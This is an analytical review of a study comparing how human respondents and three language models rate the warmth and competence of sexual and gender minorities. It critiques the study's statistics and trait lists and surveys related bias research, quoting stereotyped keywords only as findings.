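| Bisexual people, warmth | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Ostrow and Lopez word their conclusion more carefully, writing that bisexual and nonbinary people rate "consistently lower on Warmth than most other groups". If "other groups" means the five groups besides these two, this is true of the ratings from human respondents, GPT and LLaMA. Human respondents, for example, rated bisexual people less warm than three of the five (gay men, heterosexual people and women). But Gemini rated only women warmer than bisexual and nonbinary people, so "consistently" is too strong.

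They also write that all four minorities were rated lower on competence, but don't say lower than whom. The minorities score below men and heterosexual people in every column, but not always below women. People rated women as less competent than every minority except nonbinary people.

The thesis also ranks the groups by warmth and competence together. Ostrow puts bisexual and nonbinary people at the bottom for GPT and LLaMA, and gay men and lesbians at the bottom for Gemini. Adding each group's two scores gives the same bottom two for each model. In the human ratings, nonbinary people have the lowest total, at 4.87, followed by bisexual people at 5.70, only 0.07 below lesbians at 5.77.

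Adding warmth and competence into one total discards much of what the stereotype content model was meant to capture. People's ratings of men and of gay men both total 6.08, though they rated men as competent and cold and gay men as middling on both. According to the model, those two stereotypes lead to different emotions and different treatment.

Bisexual and nonbinary people are the only groups that respondents to the survey from Edinburgh rated below 3, the midpoint of the scale, on both warmth and competence. No model rated any group below 3 on both. The average ratings of bisexual women and men in the Swedish studies were never below 3 either, so the respondents to the survey from Edinburgh rated bisexual people more negatively than the Swedish participants or the models did. However, bisexual people's ratings of 2.88 and 2.82 are close to the midpoint, and a rating just below 3 means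 little more than one just above it. Nonbinary people's ratings of 2.60 and 2.27 are stronger evidence of low ratings on both dimensions.

Ostrow hypothesizes that people may look down on bisexual and nonbinary people because these groups don't fit the binaries of gay or straight and woman or man. The competence ratings fit that idea, but the human warmth ratings fit it less well, since lesbians, who belong clearly to one side of both binaries, scored almost as low as nonbinary people. Ostrow also raises the simpler possibility that small minorities get worse ratings.

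Ostrow and Lopez call bisexual and nonbinary people the "most powerless" of the minorities. The survey did not ask about power or status, and it would be circular to infer low status from the low competence ratings and then use that status to explain them.

### How closely the orders match

To compare a model's order with the human one, Ostrow and Lopez used Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The calculation takes the difference between each group's two ranks, squares it and adds up the squares. For people and GPT on competence, with 1 as the lowest rank, it goes like this:

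| Group | Rank by people | Rank by GPT | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary people | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| Bisexual people | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gay men | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Lesbians | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Heterosexual people | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Men | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 12. With *n* groups and *D* for that sum, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6*D* / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

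Here *n* is 7, so ρ = 1 − 72/336, or about 0.79.

The same calculation for the other models gives competence correlations of 0.96 for Gemini and 0.70 for LLaMA. The warmth correlations are 0.75 for GPT, 0.43 for Gemini and 0.79 for LLaMA. These results fit Ostrow and Lopez's description of the agreement as strong for competence and moderate for warmth. They treat Gemini as the outlier, which is true for warmth, but its competence order is the closest of the three to the human one. Using the faulty figure of 3.51 would have lowered GPT's warmth correlation from 0.75 to 0.39.

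The correlation of 0.79 is based on only seven groups. Of the 5,040 ways to order them, 121 (2.4%) match the human order at least as well as GPT's order does, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but not an extremely unlikely one. A model would also do better than chance if it had learned only that society sees men and heterosexual people as competent, and nothing about bisexual people.

The result also depends heavily on which groups are included, even when the ratings stay the same. All 12 points come from women's different position, which shifts three other groups by one rank each. Without women, the two orders are identical and the correlation is 1. If women are kept but men and heterosexual people are removed, the correlation drops to 0.40.

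The correlations suggest that the models and the respondents broadly agree about which groups society sees as competent, and agree less about which it sees as warm. These correlations can't establish how well a model reproduces human stereotypes in general.

### Different words for people and models

The models rated eleven words for each dimension, while people rated a shorter list from Fiske and colleagues because Ostrow and Lopez wanted to avoid tiring them. Only the models rated "nurturing", for example, which is closely tied to stereotypes of women.

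This weakens the finding that models gave higher ratings than people. If society sees a group as "able" or "capable" but not as "competitive", adding the first two words raises the average even if the stereotype is the same. The order of the groups is less affected because each model rated all seven on the same words, but an extra word can still raise one group's rating more than another's.

### Do the trait lists work?

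A more basic doubt is whether the lists measure warmth and competence at all. Halkias and Diamantopoulos (2020), in *Universal dimensions of individuals' perception*, called the measurement of the two dimensions in marketing research inconsistent and problematic. Their criticisms, which later psychologists took up, include the small, uniform samples used to develop the original scales and the unclear procedure for choosing the words.

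Friehs, Kotzur and colleagues (2022), in *Examining the Structural Validity of Stereotype Content Scales*, checked the lists by re-analysing 107 published datasets, with 31,673 English-speaking and German participants in total. The researchers tested whether the ratings behaved as the theory requires in each of the 1,093 cases where participants had rated a group or other target.

The scales did well on reliability, meaning that ratings for the words on a list tended to rise and fall together. They did much worse on two stricter tests. The ratings fit the expected two separate dimensions, with the warmth words measuring one and the competence words the other, in only about 35% of cases. The researchers could show in only about 11% of cases that the scales worked similarly enough for different targets to make the targets' averages comparable.

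The second test matters most for the Edinburgh ratings because they are compared as averages. Suppose people call nonbinary people "independent" for defying convention and men "independent" for earning their own money. Both groups might get a 4 for "independent", but comparing competence averages that include the word would then mean comparing two different qualities.

Friehs and colleagues do not conclude that research with these scales is invalid, and they note that their own earlier studies have the same weaknesses. They could not explain why comparability failed so often. Many of the datasets were small, and small samples can make good scales fail such tests. The researchers' figures come from human ratings, so we can't tell from them whether the lists work better or worse when a language model does the rating.

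Ostrow and Lopez responded to the complaint about different lists by repeating their analysis with only the words that had strong support in the work of Halkias and Diamantopoulos. They found little change in the overall pattern or in the relationship between human and model ratings. It is therefore unlikely that one or two badly chosen words produced the low scores of bisexual and nonbinary people.

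It is a weaker answer to Friehs and colleagues. A word can measure competence well in general and still mean something different when people apply it to nonbinary people than to men, and re-averaging the ratings with fewer words wouldn't reveal that. Friehs and colleagues also report that Halkias and Diamantopoulos built their scale in German, so it supports particular English words only indirectly.

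### Whose society?

The questions are about how "society" views each group, but the respondents could have come from any country. People in Norway and Mexico would have different societies in mind, and surveys in those countries have found opposite ratings of gay men, so the human average may not describe any particular society.

Ostrow replies that developers don't disclose most of the text they use to train models, so nobody can tell which country's stereotypes a model should be expected to match. Ostrow adds that surveys based on the stereotype content model have produced similar results in many countries.

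The first reply is fair, so a sample restricted to one country would not have been obviously better. The second is less convincing because, although the general pattern of mixed ratings and the link between status and competence recur across countries, a given group's position can change, as gay men's does. The study therefore measures the models' agreement with 97 mostly young English speakers, and a different sample might have agreed more with Gemini and less with GPT.

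### Small differences

Several of the rankings depend on small gaps. Ostrow reports the standard deviation of each model's answers, averaged for each group and dimension. For GPT's competence ratings, the standard deviation was 0.47 for nonbinary people, 0.40 for gay men, 0.39 for lesbians and 0.10 for bisexual people. The gaps between neighbouring groups are mostly smaller than these standard deviations. GPT rated bisexual people 0.14 above nonbinary people and 0.12 below gay men.

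However, averages vary much less than single answers. Each group's average combines 110 answers, from eleven traits with ten runs each. If the standard deviation reflects differences between runs, the uncertainty in gay men's average is about 0.40 divided by the square root of 110, or 0.04. A gap of 0.12 is then unlikely to be due to random variation between runs. Gemini's gap of 0.04 between nonbinary and bisexual people could be, and LLaMA's gap of 0.01 is too small to be meaningful.

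More runs would measure a model's answers to the same questions more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether the order of the groups would change with other traits or another wording, which is the larger uncertainty. Jeoung, Ge and Diesner had also tested GPT-3.5 with very similar prompts and, by Ostrow's account, found men's warmth and competence much closer together. That is some reason for concern, though Ostrow points out that the model had changed in the meantime and that the prompts were not identical.

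Ostrow's table gives average human ratings without any measure of spread, so any margin of error is a rough estimate. If the difference between two groups' scores had a standard deviation of 1 across respondents, the margin of error with 97 people would be about 0.2. On that assumption, the survey shows fairly clearly that people rated nonbinary people as less competent than the other minorities, and bisexual people as less competent than lesbians, by 0.31. The 0.16 gap in competence between bisexual people and gay men could be chance, as could the 0.04 gap in warmth between nonbinary people and lesbians.

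### Older models

Developers have since replaced all three models. Ostrow and Lopez acknowledge this but predict that their results will hold for newer models. They also note that others can easily repeat the method.

Their own data make the prediction more plausible for competence than for warmth. Three models from three companies all rated bisexual and nonbinary people below gay men and lesbians on competence, which suggests that the pattern comes from text that all the developers used, or very similar text. Warmth ratings from models available in the same month differed on whether bisexual and nonbinary people were among the coldest groups or the warmest, and they don't indicate which result a later model would produce.

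## Whether other questions and other models give the same picture

A rating question produces a number for competence even when competence has little to do with how people picture a group. Two further questions in the Edinburgh survey help with this problem because they gave respondents more choice. In the selection task, respondents picked the one trait that best described a group, and in the elicitation task they supplied their own keywords. Ostrow and Lopez also put both questions to the models and call the results fairly consistent with the ratings, although this is truer of the people than of the models.

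### Choosing one trait

People chose from ten favourable words from the warmth and competence lists and their ten opposites, such as "cold" for "warm". They picked unfavourable words most often for nonbinary people, followed by bisexual people, and least often for heterosexual people. This agrees with the low ratings of nonbinary people and adds to the more limited evidence about bisexual people, whose average ratings were close to those of gay men.

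According to Ostrow, people chose words for incompetence more often for women than for any other group, although nonbinary people had the lowest competence rating. For gay men and lesbians, people chose words for coldness more often than words for incompetence. Among the favourable words, they chose competence slightly more often than warmth for gay men, although gay men's ratings leaned slightly toward warmth. With 97 people making one choice each, such a small preference for competence could be due to chance.

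As in the rating task, Ostrow and Lopez gave the models only the 22 favourable words, whereas the human respondents could also choose negative ones. LLaMA still refused so often that the researchers left it out of the results. GPT and Gemini's answers could show only whether a group's description leaned toward warmth or competence, because every word counted as one or the other. A model that had learned that society thinks bisexual people are cold and incapable would still have had to pick a word like "kind" or "capable". The finding that nonbinary and bisexual people attract the most negative traits therefore comes only from the human respondents, and this task could not have confirmed it for a model.

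GPT chose warmth and competence about equally often for both groups. Gemini mostly chose warmth for them, which matches its ratings, and it strongly favored either warmth or competence for every group. Each selection prompt was run ten times per group, so these results are based on a few dozen choices at most.

### Keywords from people and from models

In the elicitation task, each model listed five keywords for a group ten times, giving reasons each time. The table shows the most frequent keywords for the four minorities.

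| | People | GPT | Gemini | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary people | confused, weird, brave, lost, weak | inclusive, diverse, empathetic, courageous, progressive | fluid, creative, brave, open-minded, diverse | gender fluidity, androgyny, expressiveness, vibrant, creativity |
| Bisexual people | confused, kind, insecure, promiscuous, indecisive | fluid, diverse, inclusive, open-minded, misunderstood | open-minded, fluid, confused, experimental, attractive | confident, visibility, fluid, flirty, inclusive |
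| Gay men | flamboyant, weak, kind, loud, outgoing | creative, resilient, stylish, empathetic, diverse | fashionable, artistic, dramatic, flamboyant, partying | creative, vulnerable, resilient, flamboyant, emotional |
| Lesbians | masculine, strong, manly, butch, loving | empathetic, resilient, strong, confident, diverse | independent, feminist, artistic, strong, masculine | strong, independent, creative, sexual, vibrant |

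People described nonbinary people as confused and lost, and bisexual people as confused and indecisive. The models mostly described the same groups with compliments. The one clear exception is Gemini's "confused" for bisexual people. GPT's "misunderstood" is about how others treat them, and LLaMA's "flirty" may be a milder version of "promiscuous".

This prompt allowed unfavourable words and asked how others view the group, so a model that repeated the survey's stereotype would have called nonbinary people confused. The most likely reason that none did so often is the training that turns a language model into a polite chatbot. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models*, asked three models for fifty characteristics that Americans associate with each of 87 social groups, and scored the answers from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). GPT-3.5 averaged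 0.19 and Mixtral, another chatbot, 0.26. A version of Llama 3 without chatbot training averaged −0.03, about neutral. They did not compare the same model before and after such training, so other differences between the three could have contributed.

Ostrow and Lopez suggest that the timing of their survey may help explain why people's answers differed from the models'. They ran it in the summer of 2024, when polarised news coverage may have made society seem more hostile to these groups than it was. A model's training text covers many years, so one summer's coverage would affect its answers less.

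The models' ratings and keywords differ in tone. GPT rated bisexual and nonbinary people lowest on competence of all seven groups, but used flattering keywords to describe society's view of them.

### Sorting the words

To compare keywords with ratings, Ostrow and Lopez had to decide which words were about warmth or competence. They started with a 2021 dictionary by Nicolas, Bai and Fiske that lists more than 14,000 words under headings such as sociability, status and ability. They counted words under morality and sociability as warmth, and words under ability and agency (roughly, assertiveness) as competence.

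The dictionary covered only 45% of the different words. For the rest, the researchers used word vectors, which are long lists of numbers that place words with related meanings and uses close together. They averaged the vectors of the eleven warmth words from the rating task, did the same for the eleven competence words, and measured how close each remaining keyword came to the two averages. The measure is cosine similarity, where *V* is the keyword's vector and *C* is one of the averages:

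similarity(*V*, *C*) = *V* · *C* / (|*V*| |*C*|).

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

A keyword counted as a warmth word if its similarity to the warmth average was above 0.55 and higher than its similarity to the competence average. The rule for competence words was the same with the two averages swapped, and a word that met neither rule counted as "other". Ostrow and Lopez chose 0.55 because it gave the best agreement with the dictionary on words the dictionary covered.

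The method counts "resilient", "brave" and "courageous" as competence. Calling someone brave does credit them with the strength to act, but people are resilient only when they have had something to endure. Ostrow and Lopez point out that such words for sexual and gender minorities also allude to discrimination, and a group could be described with many of them without anyone thinking it especially capable. Ostrow suspects that some of the competence words for bisexual and nonbinary people came from this allusion to discrimination. Counting such words as competence can affect the totals, since LLaMA's fourth keyword for nonbinary people is "vibrant" in the paper but "resilience" in the thesis.

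Sorting whole sentences instead of single words might help, because a sentence shows whether "resilient" describes a negotiator or a victim of bullying. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) provides a dataset for this purpose, with separate labels for trust, sociability and competence. Most computational work on warmth and competence still relies on word lists.

A more serious problem is that the count may leave out unfavourable words. According to the thesis, a dictionary word counted only if it was favourable. People described bisexual people as "indecisive" and "insecure", which are nearly opposites of "decisive" and "confident", two of the competence words in the rating task. If such words are left out, the results look the same whether people believe bisexual people are incompetent or have no belief about their competence.

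### How much of a stereotype is about competence

Psychologists describe this difference as one between direction, which is whether a group's description is favourable or unfavourable on a dimension, and representativeness, which is how much of the description concerns that dimension. *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024) gives the example of nurses and doctors. On rating scales, Americans give both professions similarly high scores for warmth and competence, but in their own words they mostly mention warmth for nurses and competence for doctors.

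Representativeness is the share of the words that concern the dimension, and direction is the average score of those words, counting each favourable one as 1 and each unfavourable one as −1. If "insecure" and "indecisive" are the only words about competence among the survey's five most frequent words for bisexual people, competence has a representativeness of 2/5, or 0.4, and a direction of −1. None of GPT's five words (fluid, diverse, inclusive, open-minded and misunderstood) is plainly about competence, so for GPT competence has a representativeness of 0 and no direction. Yet the competence ratings from people and from GPT were only 0.16 apart. GPT's middling score may not reflect a stereotype, as with people who give a middling score because they know of none.

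Ostrow found that the survey's respondents used the smallest shares of warmth and competence words for bisexual and nonbinary people, and especially few competence words for bisexual people. The two groups were also among those with the fewest such words in the models' answers. Part of their low competence rating may therefore reflect a stereotype that is mostly about something other than warmth or competence. The models' keywords support this interpretation better than the respondents' keywords do, because the respondents' include several that look like judgments of low competence.

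When Gemini chose from the list, it chose warmth more often than competence for bisexual and nonbinary people, but when it generated its own keywords for them, it produced more competence words than warmth words. GPT's results changed less between the two tasks, so the switch seems to be specific to Gemini rather than an effect of the task on every model.

Ostrow interprets a small share of warmth and competence words as a sign of low social regard. Nicolas and Caliskan's findings are evidence against that interpretation. In GPT-3.5's answers about the 87 groups, direction explained only about 5% of the variation in representativeness for warmth and 6% for competence, so neither predicts the other well. When Nicolas and Caliskan controlled for direction, groups with more competence words had somewhat better overall evaluations, but groups with more warmth words had worse ones. The combined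 share of warmth and competence words therefore doesn't measure regard.

They also found that the direction of a group's competence words helped to predict how favourably GPT-3.5 said American society viewed the group when there were many such words, but made no reliable difference when there were few. If the same holds for bisexual people, their low competence score is a weaker guide to their overall standing than an equally low score would be for a group that people mainly judge by ability.

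Ostrow also ran a test that didn't ask for an opinion. Anyone can inspect the probabilities LLaMA assigns to possible next words, so Ostrow gave it sentences of the form "[Group] are more ... than others" and recorded the probability of each trait. Warmth words were more likely than competence words for all seven groups, even men. Ostrow considers the test inconclusive. Words such as "kind" may be more likely than "efficient" in such a sentence whichever group it describes, so the comparison between groups is more informative. Competence words had their largest share for men and heterosexual people, as in the ratings.

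### Other models up to 2025

*STEREOMAP* (Jeoung, Ge and Diesner, 2023) had already used the Edinburgh study's main rating prompt in a much broader trial. It tested two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5, and Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. The prompt covered the groups that Fiske and colleagues had used in 2002, and a clustering program then sorted those groups by score into five clusters. Gay men were the only sexual minority among the groups. The table shows the average scores of the cluster that included gay men, not gay men's own scores.

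| | Competence | Warmth | Others in the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2002 | 3.16 | 3.14 | Black people, Muslims, blue-collar workers |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.02 | 3.33 | Men, poor people, disabled people |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.02 | 2.88 | Men, Christians, students |
| Bard | 3.49 | 4.18 | Elderly people, disabled people, Black people |

Both OpenAI models placed gay men in the middle, as people had. Bard put them among groups it rated higher on warmth than on competence. Ratings from models available in the same year thus differed more on gay men's warmth than on their competence, as did the Edinburgh models' ratings of bisexual and nonbinary people.

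Jeoung and colleagues then asked about nearly a hundred groups, including gay, lesbian, bisexual, heterosexual and transgender people but not nonbinary people. They plotted the scores on charts without printing the averages, so the scores can't be compared closely with the Edinburgh figures. They also analysed the reasons the models gave for their ratings of each group's economic success. For low-scoring groups, these reasons often mentioned stigma and discrimination. This gives some support to the suspicion that a model's low rating can reflect the prejudice a group faces, although a question about economic success is more likely to elicit such reasons than a question about competence.

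ChatGPT 4.5 is the newest model known to have described bisexual people in a study of this kind. In *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2025) added it to the three models from their earlier version and again asked for characteristics of 87 groups. The groups include gay, lesbian, bisexual, heterosexual and transgender people, but again not nonbinary people.

The researchers sorted the answers into 14 dimensions. Sociability, morality, ability and assertiveness make up warmth and competence. The other ten are appearance, beliefs, deviance, emotion, family, geography, health, occupations, social categories and status. In the 2024 version, the 14 dimensions together covered between 88% and 94% of each model's answers. Warmth and competence alone covered 54% of the answers from GPT-3.5 and Mixtral and 63% of those from Llama 3.

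Much of what the Edinburgh keywords express falls under the other ten dimensions. "Weird" is a deviance word in the dictionary that Nicolas and Caliskan used, "progressive" fits under beliefs, and LLaMA's "androgyny" and "gender fluidity" mostly restate the category itself. Nicolas and Caliskan found something similar for gay people. GPT-3.5's stereotypes of them were more about membership of social categories, while its stereotypes of heterosexual people were more about being normal. The paper puts the results for most individual groups, including bisexual people, in an online data repository, so it does not itself show where they rank on competence.

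The 2025 version also compared questions about society's stereotypes with questions about the model's "personal" stereotypes. The two wordings produced largely the same dimensions, though some were more common with one than the other. In the experiments by Kotzur and colleagues, people gave kinder answers when they spoke for themselves. The overlap in dimensions doesn't show whether models do the same, because two sets of answers can cover the same topics but differ in how favourable they are.

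### Models of 2026

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Edinburgh ratings on models released in 2026, so Ostrow and Lopez's prediction that their results will hold for newer models is still untested. Recent research provides only indirect evidence about it.

Wu, Li and Xue (2026), in *SCoUT*, replaced ratings with comparisons between pairs, which avoids the problem of answers bunching around 3. They used a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In its standard form, each group *i* has an average position *μᵢ* on a scale such as competence, and each judgment of it varies around that position with standard deviation *σᵢ*. The probability of placing group *i* above group *j* is then

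P(*i* above *j*) = Φ((*μᵢ* − *μⱼ*) / √(*σᵢ*² + *σⱼ*²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If two groups are one unit apart and both standard deviations are 1, the higher group wins about 76% of the time. From many such comparisons, a researcher can work backward to the positions.

The positions Wu and colleagues obtained predicted at least 90% of the larger open-source models' choices, and different models gave similar results. They also found parts of the models whose activity tracked warmth or competence, and could move the answers up or down either scale by altering that activity. This makes it less likely that warmth and competence scores are only a by-product of asking for numbers. However, Wu and colleagues name no groups in their abstract, so it offers no evidence specifically about bisexual or nonbinary people.

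*WinoQueer-NL* (2026) does cover nonbinary people, though it doesn't measure warmth or competence. It uses pairs of sentences to test whether Dutch language models favour stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. Its survey had 43 respondents, 19 of them bisexual and four nonbinary. Scores for nonbinary people were just below 80%, where 50% would normally mean no preference, and they stayed there when the researchers kept only the stereotypes that most respondents agreed were relevant. Language models evidently still reproduce stereotypes about nonbinary people, but the scores don't show whether those stereotypes concern competence.

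The best evidence on how current models combine warmth and competence comes from *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026), which covers 34 regional identities but no sexual or gender minorities. It reports a negative rank correlation between the two scores for each of six models, meaning that regions with higher warmth scores tended to have lower competence scores. The correlation was strongest for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, at −0.56, and weakest for GPT-5.4, at −0.16, the only one that could easily be due to chance.

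The same calculation on the seven Edinburgh groups gives −0.99 for Gemini 1.5 and about 0.04 for both GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2. Gemini was also the model that rated bisexual and nonbinary people as warmer than most other groups, which fits a trade-off in which groups rated low on competence tend to be rated high on warmth, and vice versa. Regional stereotypes may not work like stereotypes about sexuality and gender. But if current models' ratings show the same trade-off for both, bisexual and nonbinary people could still rank low on competence without ranking low on warmth.

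## Heterosexuality as the unstated norm

Whether a group's competence score is low depends on which group it is compared with. The four minorities scored below heterosexual people in the Edinburgh survey and in all three models' ratings, but not always below women. Heterosexual people are an unusual comparison group because speakers rarely mention heterosexuality and listeners usually assume it.

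### Marked and unmarked

Most people who read the word "wedding" picture a man marrying a woman. A writer who means two women has to add a qualifier, as in "same-sex wedding". Linguists call the plain word unmarked and the longer phrase marked. *QueerGen* (Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink, 2026) uses this example to introduce a study of language models. It also mentions a cousin who dreams of being a bride. Many readers will assume that the cousin is a heterosexual, cisgender woman, though the sentence does not specify the cousin's sexuality or gender identity.

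The same distinction applies to descriptions of people. "An employee" is unmarked, while "a bisexual employee" is marked, and so is "a heterosexual employee", even though it names the majority. According to Sosto and colleagues, earlier studies of language models often treated "an employee" and "a heterosexual employee" as the same neutral baseline.

A listener may assume someone is heterosexual because most people are. Heteronormativity is a stronger idea, which *Psychometric Properties of the Heteronormative Attitudes and Beliefs Scale*, a Greek study from 2026, defines as the beliefs and practices that treat heterosexuality as the only normal, desirable and acceptable form of sexual behaviour. Someone can make the assumption without holding these beliefs, so evidence that people make it doesn't show whether they hold them.

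### Whom people picture as "women" and "men"

The Swedish surveys by Klysing and colleagues tested this assumption by having some respondents rate "women" or "men" with no orientation stated. The researchers plotted each group's average warmth and competence and drew an ellipse around it to show the margin of error. In Study 1, the ellipse for "women" overlapped only with the one for heterosexual women, and the ellipse for "men" only with the one for heterosexual men. Study 2 found the same for "women", but the ellipse for "men" overlapped with those for both heterosexual men and lesbians. The researchers conclude that general gender stereotypes apply only to heterosexual women and men. They cite a similar finding that stereotypes of women and men matched those of White women and men.

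Some overlap would occur even without a norm, because most women are heterosexual and an accurate average for all women would be close to the average for heterosexual women. But the average for all women should be slightly closer to the scores of lesbians and bisexual women than the heterosexual average is, and in Study 1 it was slightly further away. Respondents rated the competence of "women" at 2.73 and heterosexual women at 2.92, with lesbians and bisexual women higher still. They rated "men" at 3.93 and heterosexual men at 3.71, with gay and bisexual men lower still. The warmth scores show the same pattern, with smaller differences.

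None of the differences between the unmarked groups and the heterosexual ones was statistically significant, so this is only a hint. One possible explanation is that the word "heterosexual" led respondents to picture someone a little less typical than "a man" or "a woman" would.

Klysing and colleagues interpret the overlap using the theory of the philosopher Judith Butler, who argued that the division into two opposite genders depends on the idea that the two complete each other in heterosexual couples. On this view, gender loses much of its established meaning without heterosexuality. The ratings fit that theory, but they would look much the same if respondents had merely pictured the most common kind of woman or man.

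### "Normal", "natural" and "traditional"

Heterosexual people's keywords in Ostrow's elicitation task are mostly about being the norm.

| | Most frequent keywords for heterosexual people |
|---|---|
| People | normal, strong, natural, competitive, conservative |
| GPT | traditional, conservative, trustworthy, friendly, honest |
| Gemini | traditional, normal, stable, family-oriented, romantic |
| LLaMA | normal, mainstream, stability, family-oriented, conservative |

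"Normal" is on every list except GPT's. Only people gave "natural", and only GPT and Gemini gave "traditional". Calling heterosexuality natural suggests that other orientations are unnatural, while "traditional" means only that it is long established. The models' training in politeness may explain why "natural" is missing from their lists, although each list includes only the five most frequent words. GPT also described men as traditional and conservative, so its descriptions of men and heterosexual people partly overlap.

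The models' answers about heterosexual people were hard to reconcile. GPT and Gemini rated them higher on competence than on warmth, yet the keywords from both models contained more warmth words than competence words. When choosing one trait from a list, Gemini mostly picked competence traits, while GPT picked competence and warmth traits about equally often. Ostrow suggests that writers seldom use the word "heterosexual", which gives models fewer chances to learn what people associate with it. If so, the models have not learned the stereotype of heterosexual people well, even though researchers most often use this group as a baseline.

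### Competence gaps from three reference points

The table shows how far the average competence ratings of bisexual and nonbinary people were above or below those of heterosexual people, those of women, and the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale.

| Group and reference point | People | GPT | Gemini | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary people, from heterosexual people | −1.45 | −0.92 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
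| Bisexual people, from heterosexual people | −0.90 | −0.78 | −0.54 | −0.51 |
| Nonbinary people, from women | −0.35 | −0.39 | +0.07 | −0.21 |
| Bisexual people, from women | +0.20 | −0.25 | +0.11 | −0.22 |
| Nonbinary people, from the midpoint | −0.73 | −0.16 | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| Bisexual people, from the midpoint | −0.18 | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

All three models reported smaller gaps between heterosexual people and the other groups than the survey's respondents did. This is the opposite of amplifying stereotypes, which researchers often worry that models do. The gap for nonbinary people was smaller mainly because the models rated them 0.57 to 0.78 higher than respondents did. Gemini's smaller gap for bisexual people was due more to its lower rating of heterosexual people.

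The results change when women are the reference point. GPT's gap between women and nonbinary people is slightly larger than the human one. Respondents rated bisexual people 0.20 above women, but GPT and LLaMA rated them more than 0.20 below. Both models rated bisexual people higher than the respondents did, but they raised women's ratings by much more, about 0.6. Bisexual people therefore ranked below women because the models' ratings showed a weaker stereotype of women as incompetent.

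Only the human rating of nonbinary people is clearly below the midpoint. The models' ratings show little sign of a stereotype when compared with the midpoint, but every model shows one when its ratings are compared with those it gives heterosexual people.

The models' ratings also spanned less of the scale, which makes every gap smaller. LLaMA's gap of 0.51 between heterosexual and bisexual people covers the whole range of its competence ratings, whereas the human gap of 0.90 covers 54% of the human range. The gap covers 74% of the range for GPT and 50% for Gemini. Relative to these ranges, the gap is larger for GPT and LLaMA than for humans. But these percentages are only a rough check, because a range depends on just two groups, the highest and the lowest rated.

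Rankings can also exaggerate a model's bias. Ostrow suggests that Gemini may amplify the stereotype of women as less competent, because it rated them lowest of the seven groups. But Gemini rated women higher than people did (2.85 versus 2.62), and its gap between women and men was smaller (1.07 points versus 1.33).

The models' longer trait list makes all these comparisons less certain. If the extra words raised every group's score equally, the gaps between groups would stay the same, but the distances from the midpoint would change. If the extra words separated the groups less than the shared words did, the models' gaps would shrink for that reason alone.

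A gap also doesn't show whether people think badly of a minority or especially well of the majority. *Implicit Sexual Attitude of Heterosexual, Gay and Bisexual Individuals* (Anselmi, Vianello and colleagues, 2013) examined this with a test of automatic associations. Heterosexual respondents strongly preferred heterosexual people, mostly because they linked them with positive traits rather than linking gay people with negative ones. Bisexual respondents also preferred heterosexual people to gay people, but negative associations with gay people contributed more to their preference. The study shows that a preference for the majority doesn't have to come from hostility to a minority, but it measured general liking, so it can't settle what produced the competence gaps.

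### Adding an identity to a sentence

Sosto and colleagues compared how language models complete unmarked, non-queer-marked and queer-marked descriptions of people. They combined ten nouns that don't reveal gender or sexuality, such as "employee", "cousin" and "neighbor", with ten unfinished sentences to make 100 unmarked prompts, such as "The employee was hired as a". They then added each of 30 identity terms to each prompt. Ten terms, including "heterosexual", "straight" and "cisgender", produced 1,000 non-queer-marked prompts. The other twenty, including "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual" and "nonbinary", produced 2,000 queer-marked prompts. Fourteen models each completed all 3,100 prompts, adding one word to each prompt.

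Four of the models, versions of BERT and RoBERTa, are masked language models, an older kind that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides. The other ten generate text from left to right, as chatbots do. Six of those, from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1 families, are open models that anyone can download. The other four, two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are closed models available only through their developers' services.

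Sosto and colleagues used automatic tools to score the completions for sentiment, regard and toxicity. Sentiment is how pleasant or unpleasant the added word is, from −1 to 1. Regard is how much respect the sentence expresses toward its subject, and toxicity is how likely the sentence is to contain insults, threats or other abuse. For regard and toxicity, the researchers hid the identity term from the scoring tool so that a word such as "lesbian" could not affect the score by itself. They also counted how many different words each model used per 100 completions.

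| Model type | Sentiment | Toxicity | Models with a significant difference in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Lowest for queer-marked subjects in all four | Higher for marked subjects | 4 of 4 |
| Open, left to right | Lowest for queer-marked subjects in four of six | Low, with small and mixed differences | 1 of 6 |
| Closed, left to right | Mostly balanced, but lowest for unmarked subjects in both Gemini models | Higher for unmarked subjects | 2 of 4 |

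The masked models gave the clearest results, and the least favourable to queer-marked subjects. BERT Large completed "The person knows how to" with "fight", but with "kill" when the person was described as pangender (having many genders). The most frequent completion for queer-marked subjects was "threat" for RoBERTa Base and "prostitute" for BERT Large. For unmarked subjects, the same two models most often wrote "doctor" and "teacher".

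The closed models' worse scores for unmarked subjects are surprising if one expects a model to favour whatever it treats as normal, but the evidence for them is limited. Toxicity differed significantly only for GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the test shows only that the three averages were not all equal, not which one differed. The unmarked average also comes from just 100 sentences, so a few rude words could shift it. On a different measure, regard, unmarked subjects received the most positive scores in 11 of the 14 models.

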